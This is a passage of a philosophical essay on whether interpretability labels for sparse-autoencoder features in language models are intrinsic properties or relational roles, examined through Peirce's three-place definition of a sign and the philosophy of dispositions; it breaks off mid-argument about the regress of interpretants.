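# Is an interpretability label for a model feature an intrinsic property or a relational role? Peirce's three-place definition of a sign applied to neural networks

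## What is a feature label, and what would make it intrinsic?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Much of its output consists of feature labels, short descriptions such as "Golden Gate Bridge" that researchers attach to single components of a network's internal activity. A language model usually writes these labels. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce held that nothing is a sign by itself, because standing for something is a role in a relation. A label appears to describe what the network contains, but it too could describe a relation between the component and something else: the rest of the network, the texts it processes, or whoever reads the label.

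Labels can also be wrong. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their labels, carried a label by OpenAI's model GPT-5 for feature 31936, at layer 15 of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. The label was "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s.'" In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a sentence to fit this label, about an analyst who checks figures, signs a report and sends it off. The feature's activity on that sentence was zero. Their own system had proposed a different label, film titles containing the word "Hates". A sentence listing three invented titles of that kind produced an activity of 12.44, about four times the highest value in Neuronpedia's records, 2.969.

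He et al. treat the GPT-5 label as a hallucination. That seems a little harsh, since "Hates" is a third-person verb in "-s", as the label says. The label's fault is that it also covers thousands of other words. The two sentences also don't show that film titles matter, because the successful one contained both the titles and "Hates". An ordinary sentence with "hates" and no film titles would have tested whether the word was enough.

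### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. In a transformer, the architecture used in today's language models, researchers often take this list from the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output.

Interpreting such a list one entry, or neuron, at a time works badly. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network fits in more meaningful components than it has neurons by giving each component its own combination of neurons. Each combination amounts to a direction in the space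 of possible activations. Here, a feature is a direction or unit in that space that researchers treat as one meaningful component. The field uses the term more loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and parts of circuits as things called features.

To find the directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rebuilds the first network's activations from a few active features out of a large learned set, its dictionary. An encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $f$, and a decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

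$$f = \sigma(W_e(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $W_e$ and $W_d$ are matrices of learned weights, the $b$ terms are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The entry $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$. Column $i$ of $W_d$ is the feature's direction, $v_i$, so the rebuilt activation is a weighted sum of directions, $\sum_i f_i v_i + b_{\text{dec}}$. Training minimises

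$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises feature activity and so keeps most features at zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

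That objective has no term for verbs, films or bridges, so training produces many numbered directions without descriptions. Training also does not settle whether the directions are really parts of the network. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or features are just a convenient description after the fact, but they took the recurrence of similar features in different models as a hint that features exist beyond any single model.

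### How a label gets written and scored

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the standard method of labelling with a language model in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the much older GPT-2. Researchers soon applied similar methods to the features of sparse autoencoders. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source system for labelling millions of these features. Their system works as follows.

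1. Researchers run the network on a broad sample of text, in this case 10 million tokens, and record where each feature is active.
2. A language model, the explainer, receives 40 passages of 32 tokens each in which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked and their strengths given. It writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. Another model call, the scorer, receives the label and fresh passages, without the recorded activity, and predicts where the feature will be active.
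4. Researchers compare the predictions with the true activity, and the agreement is the label's score.

In the 2023 method, the scorer predicted how strongly the feature would activate on each token, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Paulo and colleagues added cheaper tests. In detection, the scorer predicts whether a whole passage activates the feature, and in fuzzing, it predicts whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate it. They estimated that writing the labels costs about 200 dollars per million features.

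Current practice differs mostly in detail. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model label each feature in at most 20 words, based on ten documents. The model then predicted how active the feature would be on fifty documents. They built classifiers only from features whose predicted and true activity rankings correlated above a threshold, which was 0.7 in their main comparison.

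In 2023, the labels were mostly poor. OpenAI's companion post of the same title counted a little over 1,000 labels with scores of at least 0.8, among 307,200 neurons. Huang, Geiger and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, then distinguished two ways to read such a label. The observational reading is that the neuron is active on all and only the texts that refer to the concept the label names, and the causal reading is that the neuron mediates that concept's influence on what the network does. Even the most confident GPT-4 labels had high error rates on the observational reading and little or no causal effect on the causal one.

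The "all and only" standard explains what happened with "Hates". An explainer that is given only passages where a feature is active can easily write a label that fits all of them but also fits many passages where the feature is inactive. Templeton and colleagues separate specificity (when the feature is active, the concept is present) from sensitivity (when the concept is present, the feature is active), and found sensitivity harder to measure at scale. One way to test sensitivity is to write new text from the label and measure the feature's activity, as He and colleagues did. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) caught a similar mistake this way in *SAGE*. Neuronpedia's label for a feature in Qwen3-4b was negative contractions using "n't", but the feature responded to "can't" and showed no activity on "won't" or "don't".

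Even a label that passes these tests may describe only the inputs that activate the feature. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active on periods could be preparing a capital letter for the next word or incrementing a sentence counter, and a label based on inputs would be the same either way.

Researchers also train classifiers, called probes, to predict a chosen property, such as whether a statement is true, from activations. A probe's output for a given activation is a readout. As with a label, we can ask whether a readout is intrinsic or relational, but the question is harder because what the probe learned in training may partly determine the readout.

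### Three things that could bear the property

Philosophers have a standard test for whether a property is intrinsic, meaning that a thing has it by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) takes the test from David Lewis. If a thing has an intrinsic property, every perfect duplicate of it has that property too, whatever the surroundings. Mass passes this test, but weight fails because a duplicate on the Moon weighs less. Being an uncle also fails, because a perfect duplicate of an uncle need not have any nieces or nephews. Lewis offered other characterisations that may give different results in exotic cases, but those differences don't seem to matter for feature labels.

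A property can be both relational and intrinsic, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of having longer legs than arms. This is a relation between a person's own parts, so a duplicate of that person has the property too. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a label is intrinsic without saying what it is supposed to be intrinsic to, and there are at least three candidates.

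**The direction alone.** Feature 31936's direction is a list of numbers. Suppose an engineer copies the list into another model whose activations have the same length. The copy is identical, but it almost certainly has nothing to do with "Hates", because the other model computes its activations with different weights and may not use that direction at all. Even inside Llama, the direction does not determine when the feature is active. By the equations above, activity also depends on the encoder and on every layer that helped to produce $x$. So the label fails the test for this bearer, and the same argument applies to any label.

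Responding to "Hates" is a relational property of the direction but an intrinsic property of the whole network. An exact duplicate of Llama 3.1 8B has the same weights, so given the same text it computes the same activation at layer 15, apart from rounding noise, and the same encoder yields the same activity from it. This would be true even of a copy on a server that nobody ever looked at. A watch is similar. A mainspring drives the hands only in relation to other parts, but every duplicate of the watch contains a spring that drives its hands.

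The response to "Hates" is a property of the network, even though a sparse autoencoder picked out this direction and somebody chose the autoencoder's size and training data. One could object that the network has an activity profile of this sort for every direction anybody might pick, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition. But this objection concerns which of the network's properties deserve a label.

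**The network together with its data and a reader.** Copying the network alone would not preserve everything researchers report about its features. Neuronpedia's maximum of 2.969 depended on both the network and a particular sample of text, which is why one made-up sentence could exceed it. "Active mostly on references to the bridge" describes a proportion, which depends on the collection of texts used to measure it. GPT-5's summary of the feature as a kind of verb depends on GPT-5 as well. Copying the network, the texts and the explainer together, including the random choices in the explainer's sampling, would preserve all of these facts.

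That last result is easy to get, because almost any relation becomes intrinsic to the bearer if we choose a bearer large enough to include everything related. For example, being an uncle is a relational property of a man, but containing an uncle is an intrinsic property of his whole family, since any duplicate of the family also contains one. For a label, we therefore need to find the smallest thing whose duplicates all share the property in question.

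For labels that name something in the world, the smallest thing that determines whether the label is correct might be larger still. Imagine a duplicate of Claude 3 Sonnet in a world where the Golden Gate Bridge was never built but people wrote the same strings of letters. The "Golden Gate Bridge" feature would be active on exactly the same texts. Would it still be about the bridge? Philosophers have debated a similar question about human thoughts for decades. Individualism is the view that the content of a person's thoughts depends only on the person's intrinsic properties, and Tyler Burge attacked it in 1979.

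### Wording and content

A person or a language model chose the words of each label, but that doesn't show that all labels depend on readers. People also chose the word "mass" and the kilogram, which we use to state a rock's mass, but the rock has that mass regardless. John Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, counts mass among the observer-independent features of reality, as opposed to the observer-relative ones, which depend on us for their existence. *Screwdriver Philosophy; Searle's analysis of technical functions* gives his examples of observer-relative features: a piece of paper's being a five-dollar bill and an object's being a screwdriver.

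A label's wording is distinct from its content, which is the condition the feature is supposed to be about. Translating "Golden Gate Bridge" into Polish changes the wording and nothing in the network. Researchers can also do without wording. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes measuring how interpretable a feature is directly from the passages that activate it, for example by asking whether a judge can pick out a passage that doesn't belong among them. This still requires a judge, but weighing a rock also requires scales, and the rock's weight doesn't depend on them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and allows that a network may have concepts for which humans have no words. If that is right, a feature's content cannot consist in anyone's description of it.

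A feature's content is harder to determine than its pattern of activity, because a feature that has content can represent something wrongly. The strongest activity of the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature occurs almost entirely on references to the bridge, while weaker activity also occurs on similar bridges, tourist attractions and other monuments. Templeton and colleagues suggest that the strength of activity may reflect the network's confidence, that the feature may respond weakly to related ideas, that the autoencoder may have separated features badly, or that the label may be slightly wrong. The same record of activity fits all of these explanations, but some imply that weak activity at a different monument is a mistake or noise, and others that the feature is working as it should.

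Williams and colleagues ask what makes it the case that a state represents cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. They suggest looking at the state's relations to inputs, behavioural outputs, training examples, and other internal states. These are all relations, which fits the earlier conclusion that the direction alone does not bear the label. None of them requires an outside reader, although the later layers that turn a state into behaviour do something that looks much like reading.

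## What does it mean to call a sign a role in a three-place relation?

Whether later layers really read anything depends on what reading involves, and Peirce's definition of a sign includes an account of reading. He defined "sign" many times between the 1860s and about 1910. Three of his definitions are in volume 2 of the *Collected Papers* (CP), which Harvard published in 1932, after his death. Scholars cite this edition by volume and paragraph, so CP 2.228 is paragraph 228 of volume 2.

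### Sign, object, interpretant and ground

In CP 2.228, Peirce wrote that a sign "stands to somebody for something in some respect or capacity". What it stands for is its object. The sign also creates in that person's mind another sign, equivalent to the first or more developed, which Peirce called the interpretant. A sign stands for its object only "in reference to a sort of idea", which Peirce sometimes called the ground.

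The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs* explains the basic structure with a molehill on a lawn. The mound is the sign, the mole is the object, and the interpretant is somebody's understanding that there are moles about. The mound signifies the mole because moles make mounds of this kind, and we can treat that causal connection as the ground. Peirce called a sign that works through a real connection with its object an index. Most of the mound's other characteristics play little part, since its size varies with the mole and its colour with the soil. The object also limits what can be a sign of it, because anything that signifies the mole in this way has to show that a mole is physically present. Droppings or a pattern of sunken turf would also show this.

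If a soil scientist looks at the same mound, she may take its colour as a sign of clay under the turf. The mound has not changed, but it now has a different object, ground and interpretant, so the mound alone does not determine what it is a sign of. The duplicate test gives the same result, because a child with a bucket could make a perfect copy of the mound without any mole being involved.

In CP 2.273, Peirce says that one thing represents another when some mind, for certain purposes, treats it "as if it were that other". His examples include attorneys, diagrams and symptoms. An attorney represents her client only in legal matters, and examining her alone would not reveal whose attorney she is.

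### An effect, not a person

The gardener who sees the molehill is the interpreter, and the interpretant is the thought that the molehill produces in him. Peirce's wording makes the two easy to confuse, since both definitions mention a person or a mind. In a 1908 letter to the English philosopher Victoria, Lady Welby, he defined the interpretant as an effect "upon a person", then half withdrew those words, calling them "a sop to Cerberus" (the drugged cake that gets a visitor past the dog guarding the underworld) because "I despair of making my own broader conception understood". Jon (2025), in *Interpreter and Interpretant • Selection 2*, reads the person in this definition as a rhetorical device for getting around a difficulty in explaining the idea. That seems right, because in 1902 Peirce had already offered a definition that he said referred to human thought no more than the definition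 of a line does.

It is less clear how far the broader conception extends. In CP 2.274, Peirce imagined a sunflower that, by turning towards the sun, becomes able to reproduce a sunflower that turns in the same way. Such a flower would stand for the sun, which would make it a "representamen" in Peirce's terminology. But he said only that there might be representamens without minds, and he called thought "the chief, if not the only, mode of representation". He also reserved the word "sign", in strict usage, for representamens with mental interpretants. For neural networks it is simpler to use "sign" for both, as Peirce often did, though on his strict usage a network without a mind would contain representamens at most.

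### Why pairs are not supposed to be enough

CP 2.274 also has the most formal of the three definitions. A sign stands in a "genuine triadic relation" to its object and is capable of determining an interpretant to stand in that same relation to the same object. "Capable" leaves room for interpretants that nobody has formed yet. Each interpretant must be able to determine another, and so on endlessly. By "genuine", Peirce meant that the relation among the three members does not consist in any "complexus of dyadic relations", or bundle of two-place relations. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, by contrast, gave the sign only two parts, a sound pattern and a concept, with no separate place for an effect on an interpreter.

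The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* spells out what a bundle of this sort would look like. Take the fact that a sign $s$ means an object $o$ to an interpretant $i$. The sign relation is degenerate in this instance if the fact amounts to no more than a conjunction of the form

$$P(s) \land Q(o) \land R(i) \land T(s,o) \land U(o,i) \land W(i,s)$$

where $P$, $Q$ and $R$ each describe one member and $T$, $U$ and $W$ each relate two. Some of the six may be missing.

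The molehill suggests why Peirce thought such a conjunction would fall short. A mole made the mound, the mound caused a thought in the gardener, and the thought is about moles. All of this could be true even if the gardener believes that ants built the mound, and its shape merely reminds him of a mole in a children's book. In that case he hasn't taken the mound as a sign of moles. Someone defending the two-place analysis could add another two-place fact to exclude this case, and a defender of Peirce could then look for another counterexample, so the molehill makes Peirce's claim plausible but doesn't prove it.

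*Triadic Relations • 2* (2021) gives a clearer example from mathematics. It compares two relations among three bits, one that holds when the sum of the bits is even and one that holds when it is odd.

| Even sum | Odd sum |
|---|---|
| 000 | 111 |
| 011 | 100 |
| 101 | 010 |
| 110 | 001 |

Deleting the last bit of each triple leaves the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 in both the even and the odd column. Deleting the first or the middle bit has the same result. These sets of pairs are the relations' pairwise projections. The two relations have no triple in common, yet no one could tell them apart from their projections alone. *Relation reduction*, a page on the wiki of the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), calls such relations projectively irreducible.

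The even relation turns up in ordinary speech. Suppose that Ann and Bob are talking to each other. Write Ann as 0 and Bob as 1, "I" as 0 and "you" as 1, and put each triple in the order speaker, word, person meant. Ann's "I" means Ann (000) and her "you" means Bob (011). Bob's "I" means Bob (101) and his "you" means Ann (110). The odd relation describes a language in which the two pronouns have swapped meanings. Pairwise facts are the same in both languages: each speaker uses both words, each speaker talks about both people, and each word sometimes means Ann and sometimes Bob. To learn which language it is, a listener has to know the speaker, the word and the person meant all at once. (The third place here belongs to a speaker, not an interpretant, so this is only a relative of Peirce's triad.)

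However, this is only one sense of irreducibility, and some sign relations don't have it. OEIS also proves that two small sign relations can be fully recovered from their pairwise projections. In Ann's speech alone, for instance, "I" always means Ann and "you" always means Bob, so a list of words and the people they mean leaves nothing out. For Peirce's claim to hold for all signs, it has to be about something other than projections.

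### Peirce's reduction thesis

Peirce's reduction thesis, as logicians now call it, is a general claim about how relations can be built from simpler ones. Koshkin (2024), in *Is Peirce's reduction thesis gerrymandered?*, divides it into two parts. Some three-place relations cannot be built from one-place and two-place relations, and all relations with four or more places can be built from three-place ones. Peirce first stated the thesis in 1870, without much argument, and defended it for the rest of his life.

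Everything depends on what counts as a combination. The operation that Peirce favoured joins two relations at a shared blank, as when "brother of" and "parent of" make "brother of a parent of". The join uses up one blank on each side. If relations with $\mu$ and $\nu$ places share $\lambda$ blanks, the result has

$$\mu + \nu - 2\lambda$$

places. Joining two pairs once leaves $2 + 2 - 2 = 2$ places, so no number of such joins will turn pairs into "A gives B to C". Joining two triads once leaves four. Peirce's example was a sale, in which A sells C to B for the price D. He split it into a relation among A, C and a transaction E, and another among E, B and D.

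Critics found ways to manage with pairs alone. One construction, which goes back to the English mathematician Alfred Kempe, treats the giving as an act $x$ and relates each participant to it separately:

$$G(A,B,C) \equiv \exists x\,[G_1(x,A) \land G_2(x,B) \land G_3(x,C)]$$

We can express "A gives B to C" using only two-place relations by saying that there is an act in which A is the giver, B is the gift and C is the recipient. Leopold Löwenheim in 1915 and Willard Van Orman Quine in 1954 also reduced three-place relations to two-place ones, but they did it by treating a triple as a pair that has another pair as one of its members.

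Peirce's mature answer was that the formula contains a hidden three-place relation. The variable $x$ links three predicates, so the giver's act, the gift's act and the recipient's act must all be the same act. This relation, $x = y = z$, is called teridentity. Hans Herzberger proved a version of the thesis in 1981 and Robert Burch a fuller one in 1991, both for systems that restrict how relations may combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Peirce and Quine were both correct, because they allowed different ways of constructing relations. *Logical reduction of relations* (Koshkin 2024) makes a similar point about infinite domains, where Peirce's result under strict rules and the reduction to pairs under liberal rules are equivalent, although the apparent conflict between them fuelled a long controversy.

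This reconciliation raises a problem for Peirce. If the answer depends on the rules, he may have picked rules that favour the number three. Arthur Skidmore raised this worry in 1971, and a later critic called it gerrymandering. Koshkin replies by allowing any logical formula, but he writes out every repeated variable as an explicit identity relation. We can then draw the formula as a diagram, with relations as nodes and shared variables as lines. A connected diagram with three loose ends has to fork somewhere, and the node at the fork has at least three places. For formulas built from "and" and "there is", this means that every reduction of a non-degenerate triad uses a triad somewhere. A degenerate triad, in his sense, is one that splits into parts with no bearing on each other. Negation makes the proof much harder, but Koshkin considers the mathematics settled in Peirce's favour. I would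 more cautiously call it a result about how to count repeated variables, since a follower of Quine can still deny that writing one variable three times amounts to using a three-place relation.

The parity example is also irreducible in a stronger sense than projection. Koshkin (2026), in *Functional completeness and primitive positive decomposition of relations on finite domains*, describes a test for whether two-place relations can build a given relation among bits when the same variable may occur any number of times. The test takes any three triples in the relation and forms a new triple from the majority value in each position. If the new triple always belongs to the relation, two-place relations are enough to build it, and otherwise they are not. The triples 011, 101 and 110 give 111, which has an odd sum, so no combination of two-place relations among bits yields the even relation. This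 result depends on having only two values, however. Koshkin proves that on any finite domain with three or more elements, two-place relations are enough to build every relation under the same rules.

This dispute matters less for feature labels than one might expect, because even if being a sign did break down into relations between pairs, nothing would be a sign by itself. The third place matters because a correlation between a feature's activity and a kind of text involves only two things. On Peirce's definition, the activity is not a sign of anything unless there is also an interpretant, or at least the capacity to produce one.

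### Three ways to apply the triad to a network

Applying Peirce's triad to features means deciding what goes in each place. Jiang and Chen (2026) do this for image generators in *On Semiotic-Grounded Interpretive Evaluation of Generative Art*. They write an act of interpretation as a triple $(o, s, i)$ of object, sign and interpretant, and keep the interpreter $\eta$ separate, so that $i = \eta(s)$. In their scheme, a user's prompt is a sign, the generator is its interpreter, and the generator's internal encoding of the prompt is the interpretant. The finished image is then a new sign for whoever looks at it.

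With features, there are at least three ways to fill the places.

| Triad | Sign | Object | Interpretant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | The feature's activity | A property of the input | The label that an explainer writes |
| Processing | The feature's activity | A property of the input | An effect on the network's later layers |
| Reporting | The label | The feature | A researcher's understanding of the feature |

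In the labelling triad, the interpreter is an explainer such as GPT-5. Its label fits CP 2.228 well because it is a further sign of the same object, made more developed by being in words. Feature 31936 in Llama had two such interpretants, one about verbs ending in "-s" and one about film titles containing "Hates". Both fit the word "Hates", but one picks out its grammar and the other the title around it, much as the gardener and the soil scientist picked out different aspects of one mound. Strictly, a label interprets a recurring pattern, not a single activation. Peirce similarly distinguished a word from its occurrences. "The" may occur fifteen to twenty-five times on a page, but it is one word.

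The processing triad has no explainer and no wording. The interpretant is instead the difference that an active "Golden Gate Bridge" feature may make to what later layers compute. Peirce called the words "upon a person" in his definition a "sop to Cerberus," and that concession matters most here because the effect is not on a person. Whether later layers count as an interpreter is a separate question.

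In the reporting triad, the label is the sign. A researcher reads "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'" on Neuronpedia and expects feature 31936 to be active on "checks" and "signs". That expectation is the interpretant, and it was wrong, since the feature's activity on the sentence about the analyst was zero. Automated scoring tests this triad with a language model as the reader instead of a researcher.

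The three relations are easy to confuse because the same terms appear in different positions. The label is the interpretant in labelling and the sign in reporting. The feature's activity is the sign in labelling and processing, but in reporting the feature itself is the object. Under Peirce's formal definition, an interpretant must stand for the same object as the original sign and must also have a second triadic relation, in which its object is the original sign's relation to that object. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" can do both, since it names the bridge and a researcher can also learn from it that the feature has something to do with the bridge.

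Two researchers could disagree about whether this label depends on a reader and both be right. One says that it does, because a language model chose the words and English speakers have to understand them. The other says that it doesn't, because the feature affects the network's output whether or not anyone has labelled it. The first is talking about labelling and reporting, and the second about processing, so neither argument supports a conclusion about the other's triad. The feature's role in the network isn't conventional just because English words are, and the feature's effects on later layers don't make its label correct. GPT-5's description of feature 31936 could have been far too broad even if the feature had definite effects inside Llama.

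The question of whether a label is intrinsic therefore differs for each triad. For labelling, a duplicate has to include the explainer and the passages it received. For reporting, it has to include people or models who understand the label's words. For processing, the network and its input may be enough, if a change in a later layer can be an interpretant rather than just another effect.

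## Can something be a sign before anyone interprets it?

Feature 31936 in Llama responded to "Hates" before GPT-5 or any person described it, and researchers will probably never look at most of the features in a large dictionary. In CP 2.275, Peirce wrote that a representamen doesn't function as one until it produces an interpretant, but becomes one "as soon as it is fully capable of doing this". He added that its fitness to represent need not depend on its ever producing an interpretant, or even on its having an object. A molehill in an empty field is therefore already a sign of moles, though it doesn't function as one until somebody sees it and infers that there are moles.

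Peirce seems stricter in CP 2.308, where he says that nothing is a sign "unless it is interpreted as a sign". This agrees with the previous passage if "interpreted" here means what "functions" means there. CP 2.242 favours this more lenient reading, since it defines a representamen by its relation to an object and a possible interpretant.

The word "fully" is still open to interpretation. The imaginary sunflower represents the sun only if it can reproduce its own behaviour "without further condition". To get a label out of Llama's layer 15, somebody has to train a sparse autoencoder, record the feature's activity over a large body of text and prompt an explainer, so it is doubtful that a feature is fully capable of producing a label. Llama's later layers, however, are already in place and receive the activation every time the model runs.

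### Taking away the object or the interpretant

In CP 2.304, Peirce distinguishes three kinds of sign by whether they would keep the character that makes them significant without their object or without an interpretant. An icon, such as a pencil streak representing a geometrical line, signifies by resemblance and would keep that character even if its object had never existed. An index signifies through a real connection to its object, so it would lose that character without the object, but not without an interpretant. His example is a bullet hole in a piece of mould, as a sign of a shot. The hole would not exist without the shot, but it is there whether or not anyone works out what made it. A symbol, such as a spoken word, would lose that character without an interpretant, because it signifies only by being understood in a certain way.

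A single number resembles very little, so the icon test works better on several features together. Suppose that a network's directions for the twelve months lay in a ring. The ring would resemble the cycle of the year in the way a diagram does, through the relations among its parts, and it would keep its shape if the months had never existed outside stories. (Whether a resemblance of this kind could settle what the directions are about is another matter.)

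Feature 31936 does well on the index test. If we took the invented "Hates" titles out of the sentence that produced an activity of 12.44, the activity would presumably disappear, but if we removed every explainer, it would stay the same. For the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, the result depends on what we hold fixed. In the imagined world with the same texts but no bridge, the feature is as active as before, so its activity is an index of words and not of a bridge. But if the bridge had never existed in actual history, people would not have written those texts and training would not have produced the feature.

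Peirce was willing to count very indirect connections as real. In CP 2.261, he says that a phoenix really affects the word "phoenix", even though none exists, because speakers know descriptions of one. By that standard, activity in Claude could easily be an index of the bridge, but a standard that loose isn't very informative. The bullet-hole test with the texts held fixed is more useful, and by that test the object is the text.

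The symbol test can be applied to OpenAI's example of a neuron that is active on periods and may be preparing a capital letter for the next word. If we deleted all the layers after it, the neuron would still be active on periods, but it would no longer have anything to do with capital letters. So "active on periods" describes an index, while "prepares a capital letter" describes something that, like a symbol, depends on a later response. That response needn't be a human convention, since Peirce defines a symbol in CP 2.297 as depending on a habit, "acquired or inborn". The words of a label depend on readers more completely, because "Golden Gate Bridge" would be just a row of letters if no one understood English.

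These tests are about the character that makes something significant, which CP 2.308 distinguishes from being a sign. A researcher who says that a feature would respond to "Hates" even if nobody had ever studied it is right about the character, but needs a further argument to show that the feature would also represent "Hates".

### Interpretants that nobody has formed

Peirce later distinguished three kinds of interpretant. Petrilli (2015), in *Sign, Meaning, and Understanding in Victoria Welby and Charles S. Peirce*, quotes his explanation from a March 1909 letter to Welby. The dynamic interpretant is the effect a sign actually has on an interpreter. The immediate interpretant is the unanalysed effect the sign is "calculated to produce", before any reflection. The final interpretant is the effect the sign would have on any mind if circumstances allowed it to work out its full effect.

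The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Peirce's three kinds of interpretant with the sentence "I saw her duck under the table." A listener who concludes that a cowardly acquaintance hid under the table has formed a dynamic interpretant. The final interpretant is the understanding the listener would reach after asking enough questions, such as whether "duck" is a noun or a verb. The immediate interpretant is roughly what any English speaker could gather from the words alone, for instance that somebody is reporting something they saw.

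Only the dynamic interpretant requires that somebody has actually interpreted the sign. The immediate interpretant is the effect a sign is fit to produce, and the final interpretant is the effect it would produce under certain conditions. An unlabelled feature could therefore already have an immediate and a final interpretant, which fits what Peirce says about capacity in CP 2.275.

He also distinguished two objects of a sign, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with James Liszka's example of a half-full fuel tank. The dynamic object is the actual level of fuel. If we strike the tank, we can tell from the tone that it isn't full, but not what the level is, so the immediate object is only a less-than-full tank.

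In the labelling triad, the two rival labels for feature 31936 are dynamic interpretants, and the verbs and film titles they name are immediate objects. The dynamic object is whatever in the text drives the feature's activity, which may be neither verbs nor film titles. A correct label would have to describe this object, and the final interpretant is the description that further testing would eventually support. David Savan, a Peirce scholar, treats the final interpretant as a norm for judging dynamic interpretants. By that norm, GPT-5's label is wrong because testing overturns it, even if another explainer would have written the same one.

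No label score measures this directly, because a label can score well on a limited sample of text and still fail on text outside it. Peirce also says the final interpretant leaves "no latitude of interpretation at all", and a twenty-word label will nearly always leave some. Williams and colleagues suspect that a network has no single correct decomposition into features, in which case there may not be one final description to find.

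The final interpretant doesn't depend on any particular reader, but Peirce still defines it by what minds would conclude. A rock's mass could similarly be defined as the reading that all accurate scales would give, though most people would say the scales agree because of the mass. If the same is true of features, the dynamic object makes the label correct, and the eventual agreement of investigators is only evidence that it is correct. Peirce might not have accepted this comparison, because he tied truth more closely to the opinion that inquiry would finally reach.

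### Is the capacity to be read intrinsic?

If the capacity to be interpreted is enough to make something a sign, an unread feature could be a sign intrinsically, provided that the capacity is itself intrinsic. Philosophers call such capacities dispositions. The usual example is fragility, which a glass has even if nothing ever strikes it. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, assumes that dispositions are intrinsic, so that exact duplicates have the same dispositions if they are subject to the same laws of nature. On this view, an exact duplicate of Llama under the same laws would be as readable as the original.

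Sydney Shoemaker's example of a front-door key suggests that not all dispositions are intrinsic. The key has the disposition to open his door, but loses it if somebody changes the lock, even though the key itself stays the same. Jennifer McKitrick used the example in 2003 to argue that some dispositions are extrinsic. George Molnar's reply to the example is that the key only ever had the disposition to open locks of a certain type, and that it keeps this disposition when the lock changes. McKitrick rejects this, and adds weight, vulnerability, visibility and recognisability to the list of extrinsic dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions agrees with her that not all dispositions are intrinsic.

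Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, defends the thesis. He argues that the key keeps its disposition to open Shoemaker's door, because it would still open it if somebody put the old lock back, and because this power comes from the key's own shape and solidity. But by this reasoning every key has that disposition, since any key would open the door if somebody fitted the right lock. Park similarly argues that a city with a perfect air-defence system is still vulnerable, because it would be vulnerable if the system were destroyed. Put like that, the argument seems to imply that the city isn't vulnerable while the system is working.

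He is more persuasive about a universe that contains only a piece of glass. Most people would agree that the glass is still fragile. It is much less clear that a lone key could have the disposition to open Shoemaker's front door in a universe without Shoemaker or doors.

Visibility is the closest comparison to a feature's capacity to be read. McKitrick says that Saturn can stop being visible without any intrinsic change, for instance when clouds cover the sky. Park replies that visibility isn't a disposition of Saturn at all, because looking at Saturn changes the astronomer but not Saturn. Similarly, Llama's output needn't change when a researcher copies its activations to an autoencoder. On Park's definition, then, a feature has no disposition to be read. That seems too strict, because neat handwriting has a disposition to be read that a scrawl lacks, even though reading doesn't change the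 page.

Part of the difficulty is that readability depends on both the thing read and its reader. Lewis discusses a disc that would give him a sensation of yellow if he came near it. We can say that the disc is disposed to affect him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or that the system made up of both is disposed to respond when its parts come together. Lewis says that in ordinary cases it doesn't matter which we choose. Similarly, Llama and GPT-5 are together disposed to produce a label about verbs, given a suitable set of passages.

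But the choice matters for the duplicate test. The capacity to get a certain label from whichever explainer Neuronpedia uses today is extrinsic to Llama, because the website could switch explainers tomorrow. The capacity to get it from any explainer with GPT-5's weights, prompt and passages is intrinsic to Llama (or to Llama and the autoencoder, if we count the autoencoder as part of what the explainer reads). This is Molnar's answer about types of lock, and it works here because our description of the capacity specifies the reader.

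But every direction in Llama has a capacity of this second kind, because some possible reader would label it "bridges", just as any piece of metal would open some possible lock. If that were enough, every direction would be a sign of everything. Peirce's account rules this out for indices, because an index needs a real connection with its object as well as a possible interpretant. A reader could attach "bridges" to an arbitrary direction, but mentions of bridges would have no particular effect on that direction. So an unread feature can be a sign only of what actually influences it, and only if the capacity to produce an interpretant is enough to make it fully a sign.

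### Where the chain of interpretants stops

The interpretant is itself supposed to be a sign, and this leads to a regress. CP 2.303 has the interpretant "becoming in turn a sign, and so on ad infinitum". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out what happens if we suppose that the series ends:

1. The last sign in the series has no interpretant, so it isn't a sign after all.
2. Interpretants have to be signs, so it isn't an interpretant either.
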